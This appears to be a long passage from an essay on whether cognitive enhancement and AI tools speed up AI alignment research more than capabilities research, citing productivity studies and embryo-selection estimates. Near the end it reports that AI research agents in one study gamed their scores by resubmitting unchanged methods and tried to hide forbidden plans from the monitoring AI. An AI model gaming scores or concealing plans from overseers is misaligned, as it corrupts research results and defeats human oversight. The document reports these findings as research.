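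Bostrom explains in the same chapter that understanding a danger does not always stop people from creating it. If a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it but does a larger harm to the world, even a largely altruistic researcher might reason that somebody else will develop it anyway, so their own country might as well have the benefit. Bostrom also cites a report that staff and cadets at the West Point military academy agreed that the US government would not restrain AI research even if it risked catastrophe, for fear of what rivals would gain. Greater intelligence would help such people see the harm without changing their incentives.

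### When researchers can practise on real systems

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl to help them build nests. A few stay behind to work out how to tame it, and find this very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom thought alignment researchers were in much the same position. He expected experiments to play a large part in building AI but only a limited part in solving the control problem. He therefore thought greater intelligence would speed up research on control more than research on building AI.

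Much alignment research is now experimental. Researchers train AI systems, test how they behave and try out safeguards on them. Smarter researchers may still have to wait for the results. Whether enhancement still favours safety over capabilities depends on how much of each kind of research consists of thinking.

Suppose enhancement doubles the speed of thinking but not of experiments, and researchers alternate between the two. A project that was 80% thinking would take 60% as long as before, and one that was 40% thinking would take 80% as long. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the risk without enhancement is 37%.

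| Share of alignment research that is thinking | AI development is 20% thinking | AI development is 40% thinking | AI development is 60% thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| 60% | 28% | 32% | 37% |
| 40% | 32% | 37% | 42% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 46% |

Bostrom's 2014 view corresponds to the top row, where enhancement lowers the risk in every case. If thinking makes up 40% of AI development, and its share of alignment research has fallen from 80% to 40%, the benefit disappears because the two shares are equal. The benefit remains if AI development depends even more on things that intelligence cannot speed up, such as long training runs and the construction of chip factories. These shares are illustrative, but because the result depends on both of them, evidence about alignment research alone cannot settle the question.

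The simple split between thinking and waiting ignores the quality of the experiments. A good theorist may see that one test can replace ten, which would save time in both fields. Alignment researchers also learn some things only when more capable systems exist, so faster AI development would let them run some experiments sooner, as in the earlier version of the example where preparedness came partly from experience.

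Some of the control problem also cannot be tested directly. Researchers can experiment on a system that they are able to switch off, but they still have to judge whether the result will hold for one that could stop them from switching it off. That judgement depends on theory and foresight, as Bostrom thought the whole problem did. The growth of experimental work therefore weakens his argument without removing its basis. The extent depends on how far lessons from present systems apply to much stronger ones.

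### Cleverness without better morals

Scientific progress lets smaller groups do greater harm. In the mid-20th century, only a few states could build nuclear weapons, but many more people may eventually be able to make biological ones. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this counts against cognitive enhancement, because it would speed up the underlying science before people's moral character had improved. They wanted moral enhancement, which might use drugs or genetic changes to make people more altruistic or just. According to Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu concluded that there is an urgent duty to pursue moral enhancement first and, while it remains a distant prospect, at least one good reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement.

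Persson and Savulescu granted that there were also reasons in favour of cognitive enhancement, and they did not try to settle whether this reason against it outweighed them. Since research on cognitive enhancement was likely to continue, they asked for research on moral enhancement to accompany it.

They worry about the worst people rather than the average person. Suppose one person in a million would kill everybody if they could. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 0.1%, but if a million have the means, it is 63%. Moral enhancement that changed nine in ten of the dangerous people would cut the risk from 63% to 9.5%. If those people refused it, the risk would stay at 63% even if everybody else became kinder.

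*Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) notes the difficulty of forcing immoral people to take drugs for the greater good, but argues that deciding who would design the programme is a deeper problem. If people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu think, any policy written before enhancement will reflect those deficiencies, while enhancing people before agreeing on principles seems hasty. The objection has some force against a compulsory worldwide programme, but it doesn't hold as a general rule, because imperfect people have often made laws that restrained their own worst behaviour.

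The philosopher John Harris objected that holding back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is available would delay progress that saves lives. Gordon and Ragonese argue that it would also threaten moral enhancement, because safely making people more just would require considerable scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might help researchers make. Bostrom calls this kind of dependence a technology coupling, where developing one technology tends to lead to another, sometimes because the first is a necessary step towards the second. If moral enhancement depends on smarter scientists, holding back cognitive enhancement would delay both, and moral enhancement might never come first.

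Harris also thought that cognitive enhancement would do much to improve behaviour, because people who reason better would see more clearly what they ought to do. Persson and Savulescu can reply that people often know what is right and do something else. Other critics doubt that anyone can cleanly separate cognitive from moral enhancement, since thinking well requires some moral qualities, such as honesty and a willingness to listen to people who disagree.

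Persson and Savulescu describe the danger of deliberate misuse, whereas the control problem would remain even if everyone building AI meant well. Cognitive enhancement might therefore make superintelligence safer and biological weapons more dangerous. Better morals could still help with AI indirectly, because a researcher who cared more about harm to strangers would be less willing to pursue a small national benefit that harmed the rest of the world.

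### Reflection as a better target

Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, lists cognitive enhancement among the changes whose overall effect could be good or bad. He puts education in general in the same category because it speeds up technology as well as wisdom. His own priority is reducing suffering, but he argues that people with many different values would benefit from a more reflective world. He would rather encourage people to ask which futures they want, how much control they have over them, and which institutions would help them cooperate.

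Tomasik imagines that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so rapidly that they were about to build general AI. He thinks their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but less than they did over the centuries that actually followed. They would have had less philosophical understanding and worse political structures, and would have made worse decisions. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

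Bostrom would reply that the lost centuries don't matter if people can do the same thinking in less time. The disagreement is about how much of those centuries' progress came from thinking. Some of it came from scholarship, which cleverer people could have done faster, but some came from living under bad governments and slowly finding better ones. We can't work out how much came from each using the crystal comparison or the medieval example, which rests on the assumption that wisdom would have failed to keep up.

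Tomasik himself sets out a better test in his discussion of economic growth. If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, the test is whether a given increase in output brings more wisdom when growth is fast or slow, not just whether wisdom grows faster when the economy does. Suppose fast growth doubles the economy in ten years and raises wisdom by 3% a year, while slow growth doubles it in thirty years and raises wisdom by 2% a year. Wisdom grows faster in the first case, but by the time the economy has doubled, wisdom has risen by only 34%, compared with 81% in the second.

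He also gives reasons for not waiting. The present may be an unusually good time, and conditions could deteriorate if, for example, the United States and China entered a cold war. Faster growth might also encourage trade and make conflict less attractive.

Tomasik warns that if most of society slowed down to reflect while the people pursuing the fastest breakthroughs did not, cautious people would have less chance of winning the race. He therefore wants reflection to spread to all the parties and countries involved. He mentions better forecasting and prediction markets, which Carl Shulman had suggested, but notes that these would indirectly speed up technology too. He also guesses that work aimed directly at the philosophical problems of AI does more good per dollar than encouraging reflection in general.

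The two targets overlap because Bostrom expected smarter people to show more foresight. Tomasik, however, wants to encourage foresight without necessarily making everyone better at engineering. His target is more selective, so it is more likely to produce the right kind of differential acceleration, if someone can find a way to reach it on a large scale.

### Small gains from drugs and implants

This would matter little if nobody could make healthy people much smarter. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) reviewed the methods then available, from education and exercise to drugs and brain stimulation. They warned that many were experimental or had small effects, and that many would probably work less well than their promoters claimed.

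Modafinil was one of the more promising drugs. It was developed to treat narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, but it also improved healthy volunteers' performance on tests such as repeating strings of digits and remembering visual patterns. Volunteers seemed to consider problems more thoroughly before answering. In sleep-deprived doctors, the drug improved attention and working memory. Modafinil and amphetamine kept people's performance up better than naps did over 24 hours without normal sleep, but naps worked better over 48 hours.

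Bostrom and Sandberg noted that modafinil, like drugs that act on the dopamine system, helped low performers more, and they thought this might be a general pattern. If it is, such drugs would narrow the gap between average and exceptional thinkers but do little for the exceptional ones, on whom the first part of Bostrom's argument for enhancement depends. A drug that helps a tired engineer get through a routine task could easily do more for AI development than for the control problem.

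By 2014, Bostrom considered the effects of existing smart drugs variable, small and generally dubious. He also thought it implausible that a chemical could dramatically raise a healthy person's intelligence, because the brain depends on a delicate balance among many processes. He saw more promise in preventing damage early in life. Adding iodine to salt costs a few cents per person a year and prevents a deficiency that can lower intelligence for life. Preventing the deficiency might not directly produce a genius, but it would give more people the chance to become scientists.

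Brain implants carry risks that a healthy person would accept only for a large benefit, and a computer outside the body already provides most of what an implant could. Bostrom reported a study in which patients who had received implants for Parkinson's disease had worse verbal fluency, attention and memory than a comparison group. An experimental implant did improve rats' ability to remember which of two levers to press beyond its normal level, but Bostrom doubted that the method would extend easily to more complicated kinds of thought.

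Small cognitive gains could still add up across many people. HotAir quotes a calculation by Bostrom that a 1% gain in all-round cognitive performance would be hardly noticeable in one person, but that if all 10 million existing scientists had it, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 more joined them. The 100,000 is 1% of 10 million, which assumes that scientific output rises in proportion to performance and that nothing else, such as a shortage of equipment, holds the scientists back.

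Even if both assumptions are right, a 1% gain shared equally by every scientist would be close to a universal speed-up of research. If 50,000 scientists were building AI and 500 were working on control, the gain would be equivalent to adding 500 people to the first group and 5 to the second, so the ratio between them would still be 100 to 1. By contrast, funders who hired 100,000 more scientists could assign all of them to control. The two ways of speeding up science by 1% could therefore have very different effects on safety.

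### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection could in principle bring larger gains. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb. If there are several embryos, parents could have them tested and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers don't need to know how the variants affect the brain, only which ones tend to go with higher scores on intelligence tests in large samples.

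The expected gain, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is approximately

gain = 15 × √(v/2) × Eₙ.

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score captures. The formula uses half of v because only about half of this genetic variation occurs between siblings. Eₙ is how far above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls on average, in standard deviations. Eₙ is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

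Bostrom's estimates assume complete information about the common variants that affect intelligence, and correspond to a v of 50%. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis based on 2016–2017 technology, finds that these variants explain at least a third of the variation in intelligence scores. It derives an upper limit of 9 points for the gain from selecting the best of ten embryos. The table shows average gains in IQ points for these values of v and for less informative genetic scores.

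| Variation that the score captures | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Because the formula contains a square root, a score that captures a tenth as much variation still provides nearly a third of the gain. Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. Bostrom gives 18.8 points for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000, but notes that IVF typically produces fewer than ten.

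These are expected averages, and a particular couple may gain less. According to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, the scores are more useful for populations than for individuals, and work best for people who resemble those in the original genetic studies. Parents of different ancestry can therefore expect less from the same test. The review *Foretelling the Future* describes the method as still experimental and says that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes.

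Companies nevertheless already sell parents tests to help them choose embryos deemed "intelligent", Ishii (2026) reports in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*. He expects use to grow despite substantial clinical uncertainty, and warns that children may disappoint their parents because upbringing and the children's own choices also matter. He wants professional societies and policymakers to consider prohibiting the practice, although they might eventually allow it for serious diseases that appear late in life. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that the tests are not part of standard care at fertility clinics, and that professional societies have warned that the tests are not ready for that use.

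A rise in IQ scores may not bring a matching rise in the ability to solve new problems. Bostrom and Sandberg cite the Flynn effect, an increase in IQ scores of about 2.5 points a decade in most Western countries. They conclude that it mostly reflects changes in which forms of intelligence people develop, rather than a general increase in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Genetic selection might raise general ability more directly, but the Flynn effect shows that higher IQ scores alone are weak evidence that people will make more scientific discoveries.

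The effect on society also depends on how many parents take part. Bostrom expected that selecting the best of ten embryos would have a negligible social impact for a generation if only about 0.25% of parents did it. He thought that if 10% did, a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates might be enhanced. Parents would also have to trade intelligence against health, looks and other traits. Some governments might encourage selection for obedience and conformity outside the ruling group, which could make a population easier to govern without making it better at questioning a dangerous AI project.

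Public opinion of embryo selection might change quickly if the method worked. In a 2004 poll that Bostrom cites, 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, while 68% approved of doing so to avoid fatal childhood disease. Attitudes to IVF changed sharply in the late 1970s. A few years before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, 18% of Americans said they would use it to treat infertility, and shortly after her birth 53% said so.

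### Twenty years to grow up

Children born from selected embryos must grow up before they can help with research. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic information, ten years for the practice to spread and another twenty to twenty-five for the children to become productive. That is 35 to 45 years from 2014, so he expected no significant effect on society before the middle of the century. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, similarly predicted that selection on its own would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years.

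They saw potential for much larger gains in making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Couples could then choose from far more embryos, and laboratories might also run many generations of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. Bostrom describes a procedure in which a laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into further embryos and repeat. Each round might take six months or less. Ten rounds could in theory raise IQ by up to 130 points, although he expected diminishing returns to make the real gain smaller. Scores so far beyond the range of existing tests also have no clear meaning.

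This would shorten the selection process but not childhood. The technique had produced fertile offspring in mice by 2014, but one expert whom Bostrom quotes thought its use in humans might be "10 or even 50 years in the future". Even if it were ready in ten years, the first children would reach their mid-twenties around 2060.

A child conceived today with existing methods would turn eighteen in 2045. Forethought's note compares two dates for fully automated AI research, the end of 2027 and 2045. On either schedule, embryo selection would come too late to improve human research on the control problem before AI systems had taken over AI research. Drugs could take effect within hours, but the evidence for large gains from them is poor, so the biological methods with the greatest potential are also the slowest.

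Enhancement and an AI slowdown could work together if the slowdown lasted for decades. Fixing the pace of AI development would remove the main objection to enhancement. In the earlier example, if preparedness grew 50% faster while regulators kept capability growth at its original pace, the risk would fall from 37% to 22%. However, the regulators would need to enforce the limit against companies whose staff had also become smarter.

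Most of the benefit of such a plan would come from the slowdown. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, a forty-year delay would reduce the risk from superintelligence from 50% to 10% without any enhancement. If selected researchers made alignment progress 50% faster for the last 15 years, the risk would fall to 2.5%. They would have contributed 7.5 points, compared with 40 from ordinary research. If the delay lasted only 25 years, they would contribute nothing. Other existential dangers of 0.1% a year would add about 4% over the forty years, offsetting roughly half of the gain from enhancement.

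Cognitive enhancement can also come from computers. Bostrom and Sandberg observed in 2009 that computing and information technology had so far produced the most dramatic advances in people's ability to process information. Researchers can use an AI system that helps them think as soon as its developers release it. Its effect on safety depends on whether it helps more with building AI or with controlling it.

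## Which work AI speeds up most

AI tools usually speed up some of a researcher's tasks but not others. Most of the evidence on which tasks speed up comes from software development, where output is easy to count. A smaller amount comes from AI research itself.

### From one task to a whole project

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier, has a simple formula. If one part of a job takes up a share s of the original time and becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

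1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose coding is 30% of a research project and AI makes it 10 times as fast. Coding then takes 3% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the project runs 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the figure would be only 1.43.

After the speed-up, coding takes only 4% of the project's time, so better coding tools would barely make the project any faster. Halving the time spent on everything else would make it 2.6 times as fast as it was originally.

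The law assumes that people keep doing the other steps as before. But a team under pressure can skip a slow step, do it less thoroughly or hand it to a machine. The project then speeds up more than the law predicts, but people may lose the protection the slow step provided.

### Controlled tests

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tried twice to find out how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. In the first trial, in early 2025, it recruited 16 developers who worked on their own open-source projects, according to the programmer Willison's weblog. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to a blog post by Dubach, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

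That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second one in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original group 18% less time and the new group 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

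Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the developer leaves out the last two tasks, the trial will show no effect.

Both trials measured ordinary programming, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI on alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at or with the AI company Anthropic, and the AI agents they tested ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten ways AI systems misbehave, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a way to retrain a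 small language model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method scored 50%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests by taking the geometric mean, which strongly penalises uneven results. A method that scored 81% on one test and 1% on another would get 9% overall, compared with 41% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

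The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running a team of five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour per agent and excluding the cost of the chips, while an eight-hour day from one human researcher cost $1,200.

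However, the people had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison of ability. The results are better read as evidence that AI greatly speeds up the search for a fix once somebody has built good tests. When agents worked towards a single test, their methods did not carry over to others, so the results depended on the quality and variety of the tests. The experiment did not speed up the work of choosing and validating the tests.

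Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. For problems of this kind, a lack of human guidance on which direction to take may no longer limit progress.

In a smaller study, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 started, and the test did not cover other kinds of misbehaviour.

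*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that have no automatic score. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The people who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

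The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

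The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never accepted one, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

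Chen's and Kirgis's main experiments used the same AI model, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks and the way the agents were organised than because of the model's underlying ability. Chen's agents received a reliable score after every attempt, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The results therefore don't show that AI is better at alignment research than at other AI research.

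### What happens at work

Workplace records cover whole jobs over months or years, unlike short trials. But people choose when and how much to use AI, so it is harder to tell what AI caused.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before merging it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year.

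Among the 564 developers with enough data, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, both statistically weak, although He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience.

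The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so the developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance.

Reviewers could not keep up as the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each one roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

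These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human review more than doubled. They also imply that the number without one rose about ninefold, because total output grew much faster than reviewers' capacity. This is differential acceleration within one company, since writing code sped up more than human checking did. The company filled much of the gap with automated checks.

It is not clear how much harm this did. Developers later undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure security problems, service failures or maintenance difficulties, some of which might take years to appear.

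In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the effects of AI from writing code to releasing software. They used records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

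| What the study counted | Level after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the human work needed at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human effort.

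A simplified calculation shows how strong that limit is. Suppose a stage combines AI output and human effort with equal weight, and human effort stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25, doubling AI output raises the result by 21%. Multiplying AI output by ten raises the result by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing.

The gain shrank again once the software reached the public. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

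Both studies describe commercial or open-source software, so their percentages may not apply to AI laboratories. But they show why the output of the fastest step is a bad measure of progress in the whole process. A laboratory that reported only lines of code would seem much faster even if its research had hardly sped up.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI laboratories have the most relevant information about AI research, but they choose what to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. Anthropic calls this a case of Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports the same bottleneck, based on the same Anthropic document.

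*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff there estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. One reason for caution about such estimates is that developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

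OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find the tools valuable, but it measures how much computing power they use, not how much work they produce. OpenAI also didn't give the starting share, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was. A rise from 0.01% to 1%, for example, would be hundredfold. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models does not mention this contribution.

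One of Anthropic's measures tests judgement, the main weakness of Kirgis's agents. Anthropic compared AI with its own researchers on research decisions, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If the comparison is sound, AI's judgement is improving as well as its coding. But making a good decision at one point in a project is easier than recognising, after days of work, that the whole approach has failed.

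Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could speed itself up without any growth in staff or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is greater than 1, but if it is less than 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

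They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the score. In the past, tripling efficiency has taken about three times as much research effort. So the loop can sustain itself only if those 7 points triple research effort, which means each point raises it by roughly 15%.

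To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made researchers four times as productive between the two models, the gain was about 9% per point. If it made them twice as productive, the gain was about 4%. Both figures are below the threshold. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so these averages may understate the effect of the most recent points, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

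They describe a second method, which uses company budgets. If companies spend their money efficiently, the effect of better AI on research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI models. Together, the older estimates they cite and the 15% threshold imply that this share would have to be at least half. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments, though they have almost no data. The second method therefore points to a weaker loop than the staff surveys do, but one of its inputs comes from a 2023 study and may be out of date.

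Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress. In the simplest version of the model, a loop at 60% of the necessary strength would make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would with no feedback, as long as people kept adding resources at the same rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar threshold using a separate model, and concludes that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has passed it. In the simplest form of that model, raising the overall pace of development strengthens both the feedback and the difficulties that slow it down, so a uniform speed-up again changes the timing but not whether the loop sustains itself.

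The loop may also run much faster in some kinds of work than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when an agent tries to make a program run faster. It may help less with designing new kinds of model, where a fair test can take a lot of resources. They call rapid progress in the first kind of work "narrow" acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. If a system needs two processes that use equal resources and AI improves only one, the system becomes at most twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then slow until AI could improve the other process too.

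### Alignment research and capabilities research

None of these studies gave the same AI help to alignment and capabilities researchers and compared the results, so the closest comparison is between separate experiments. Chen's agents beat human researchers who had up to eight hours on alignment problems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, reports from AI companies show that AI models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on problems such as making AI training more efficient, though the models did poorly on complex debugging. But Chen's participants could not revise their ideas, and the experiments used different scores, so comparing the hours does not establish which field gained more.

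One reason to expect alignment research to gain more is that some of it needs little computing power. Chen's agents could test an idea in half an hour on one chip, whereas capabilities research may have to wait for much larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If computing power is the main constraint, adding AI workers will not help much. However, it is uncertain how far extra labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure this, and it was inconclusive.

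Alignment research could also speed up more because fewer people work on it. In the earlier example, 50,000 scientists were building AI and 500 were working on control. If each group gained AI labour equal to 5,000 people, and output rose in proportion to labour, capabilities research would become 1.1 times as fast and alignment research 11 times as fast. This would happen only if someone decided to give alignment far more than its usual share of AI labour.

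The main reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research is that capabilities results are often easier to check. Researchers can test whether a change makes a model better at mathematics by giving the model new problems with known answers. Alignment researchers cannot test some parts of the control problem directly, and even when they can run a test, they may not know whether a system behaves well only because it has detected the test.

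*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI doing it were not trying to deceive anyone. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. AI agents might therefore produce convincing work with systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe a new system was safe when it was not, which is worse than knowing they had failed to find a solution.

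Such mistakes would also distort any measurement of the speed-up. If AI doubled the number of alignment results but half of them were wrong and nobody noticed, the field would appear to be moving twice as fast. But it would be producing no more reliable knowledge than before, so preparedness, in Bostrom's sense, would not have improved.

Even when the research had clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck. Some tried to hide forbidden plans from the AI system that checked their proposals. Monitors and isolated test data kept cheating out of the reported results, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed. Similar safeguards would be difficult to build for research that has no agreed score.

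Chen and colleagues suspect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. The most serious failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long trials to see whether a fix had worked. Their experiment did not test this argument, which concerns future systems. If it is right, the advantage of cheap, quick experiments will shrink as AI becomes more capable.

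However, capabilities and alignment research both include some work that is easy to check and some that is hard to check. Chen's ten failures belong to alignment and have usable tests, while Kirgis's questions came from ordinary machine-learning papers and agents could not answer them well. None of these studies measured the proportions of the two kinds of work in either field.

Those proportions matter more as AI improves. Suppose AI can speed up 90% of capabilities research and 70% of alignment research. If it doubles the speed of that work, Amdahl's law implies that capabilities research overall becomes 1.8 times as fast and alignment research 1.5 times. If it makes the same work almost instantaneous, capabilities research becomes 10 times as fast and alignment research only 3.3 times. In the earlier example of capability and preparedness, the risk would rise from 37% to 43% with the doubling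 and to 72% with almost instantaneous work. If the two shares were swapped, almost instantaneous work would cut the risk to 5%.

Better data could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computing power they spend running AI models for different kinds of research. If companies listed alignment separately, outsiders could at least see which field received more AI labour. To compare results, researchers could repeat Kirgis's experiment with unpublished questions from both fields, giving the agents equal time and money. The original authors would be well placed to judge whether an agent had answered their question, but in alignment they might miss the same mistakes the agent did.

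## Forecasts of technology outrunning institutions

AI may also open a gap outside AI research if it speeds up invention in general while the laws, elections and negotiations that deal with new inventions carry on at their old pace. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that, unless people agree to slow AI down, they think it will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that such a decade would be hard in its own way, largely because human decisions would struggle to keep up, though they do not claim it would be worse than a slow century.

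### Counting artificial researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimate its growth from two trends in early 2025. The computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so the same hardware could run ten times as many copies. Together, these trends multiply AI research effort by about 25 each year. This estimate excludes roughly threefold yearly gains from improvements made after a model's main training, and any extra benefit from making the AI researchers smarter rather than more numerous.

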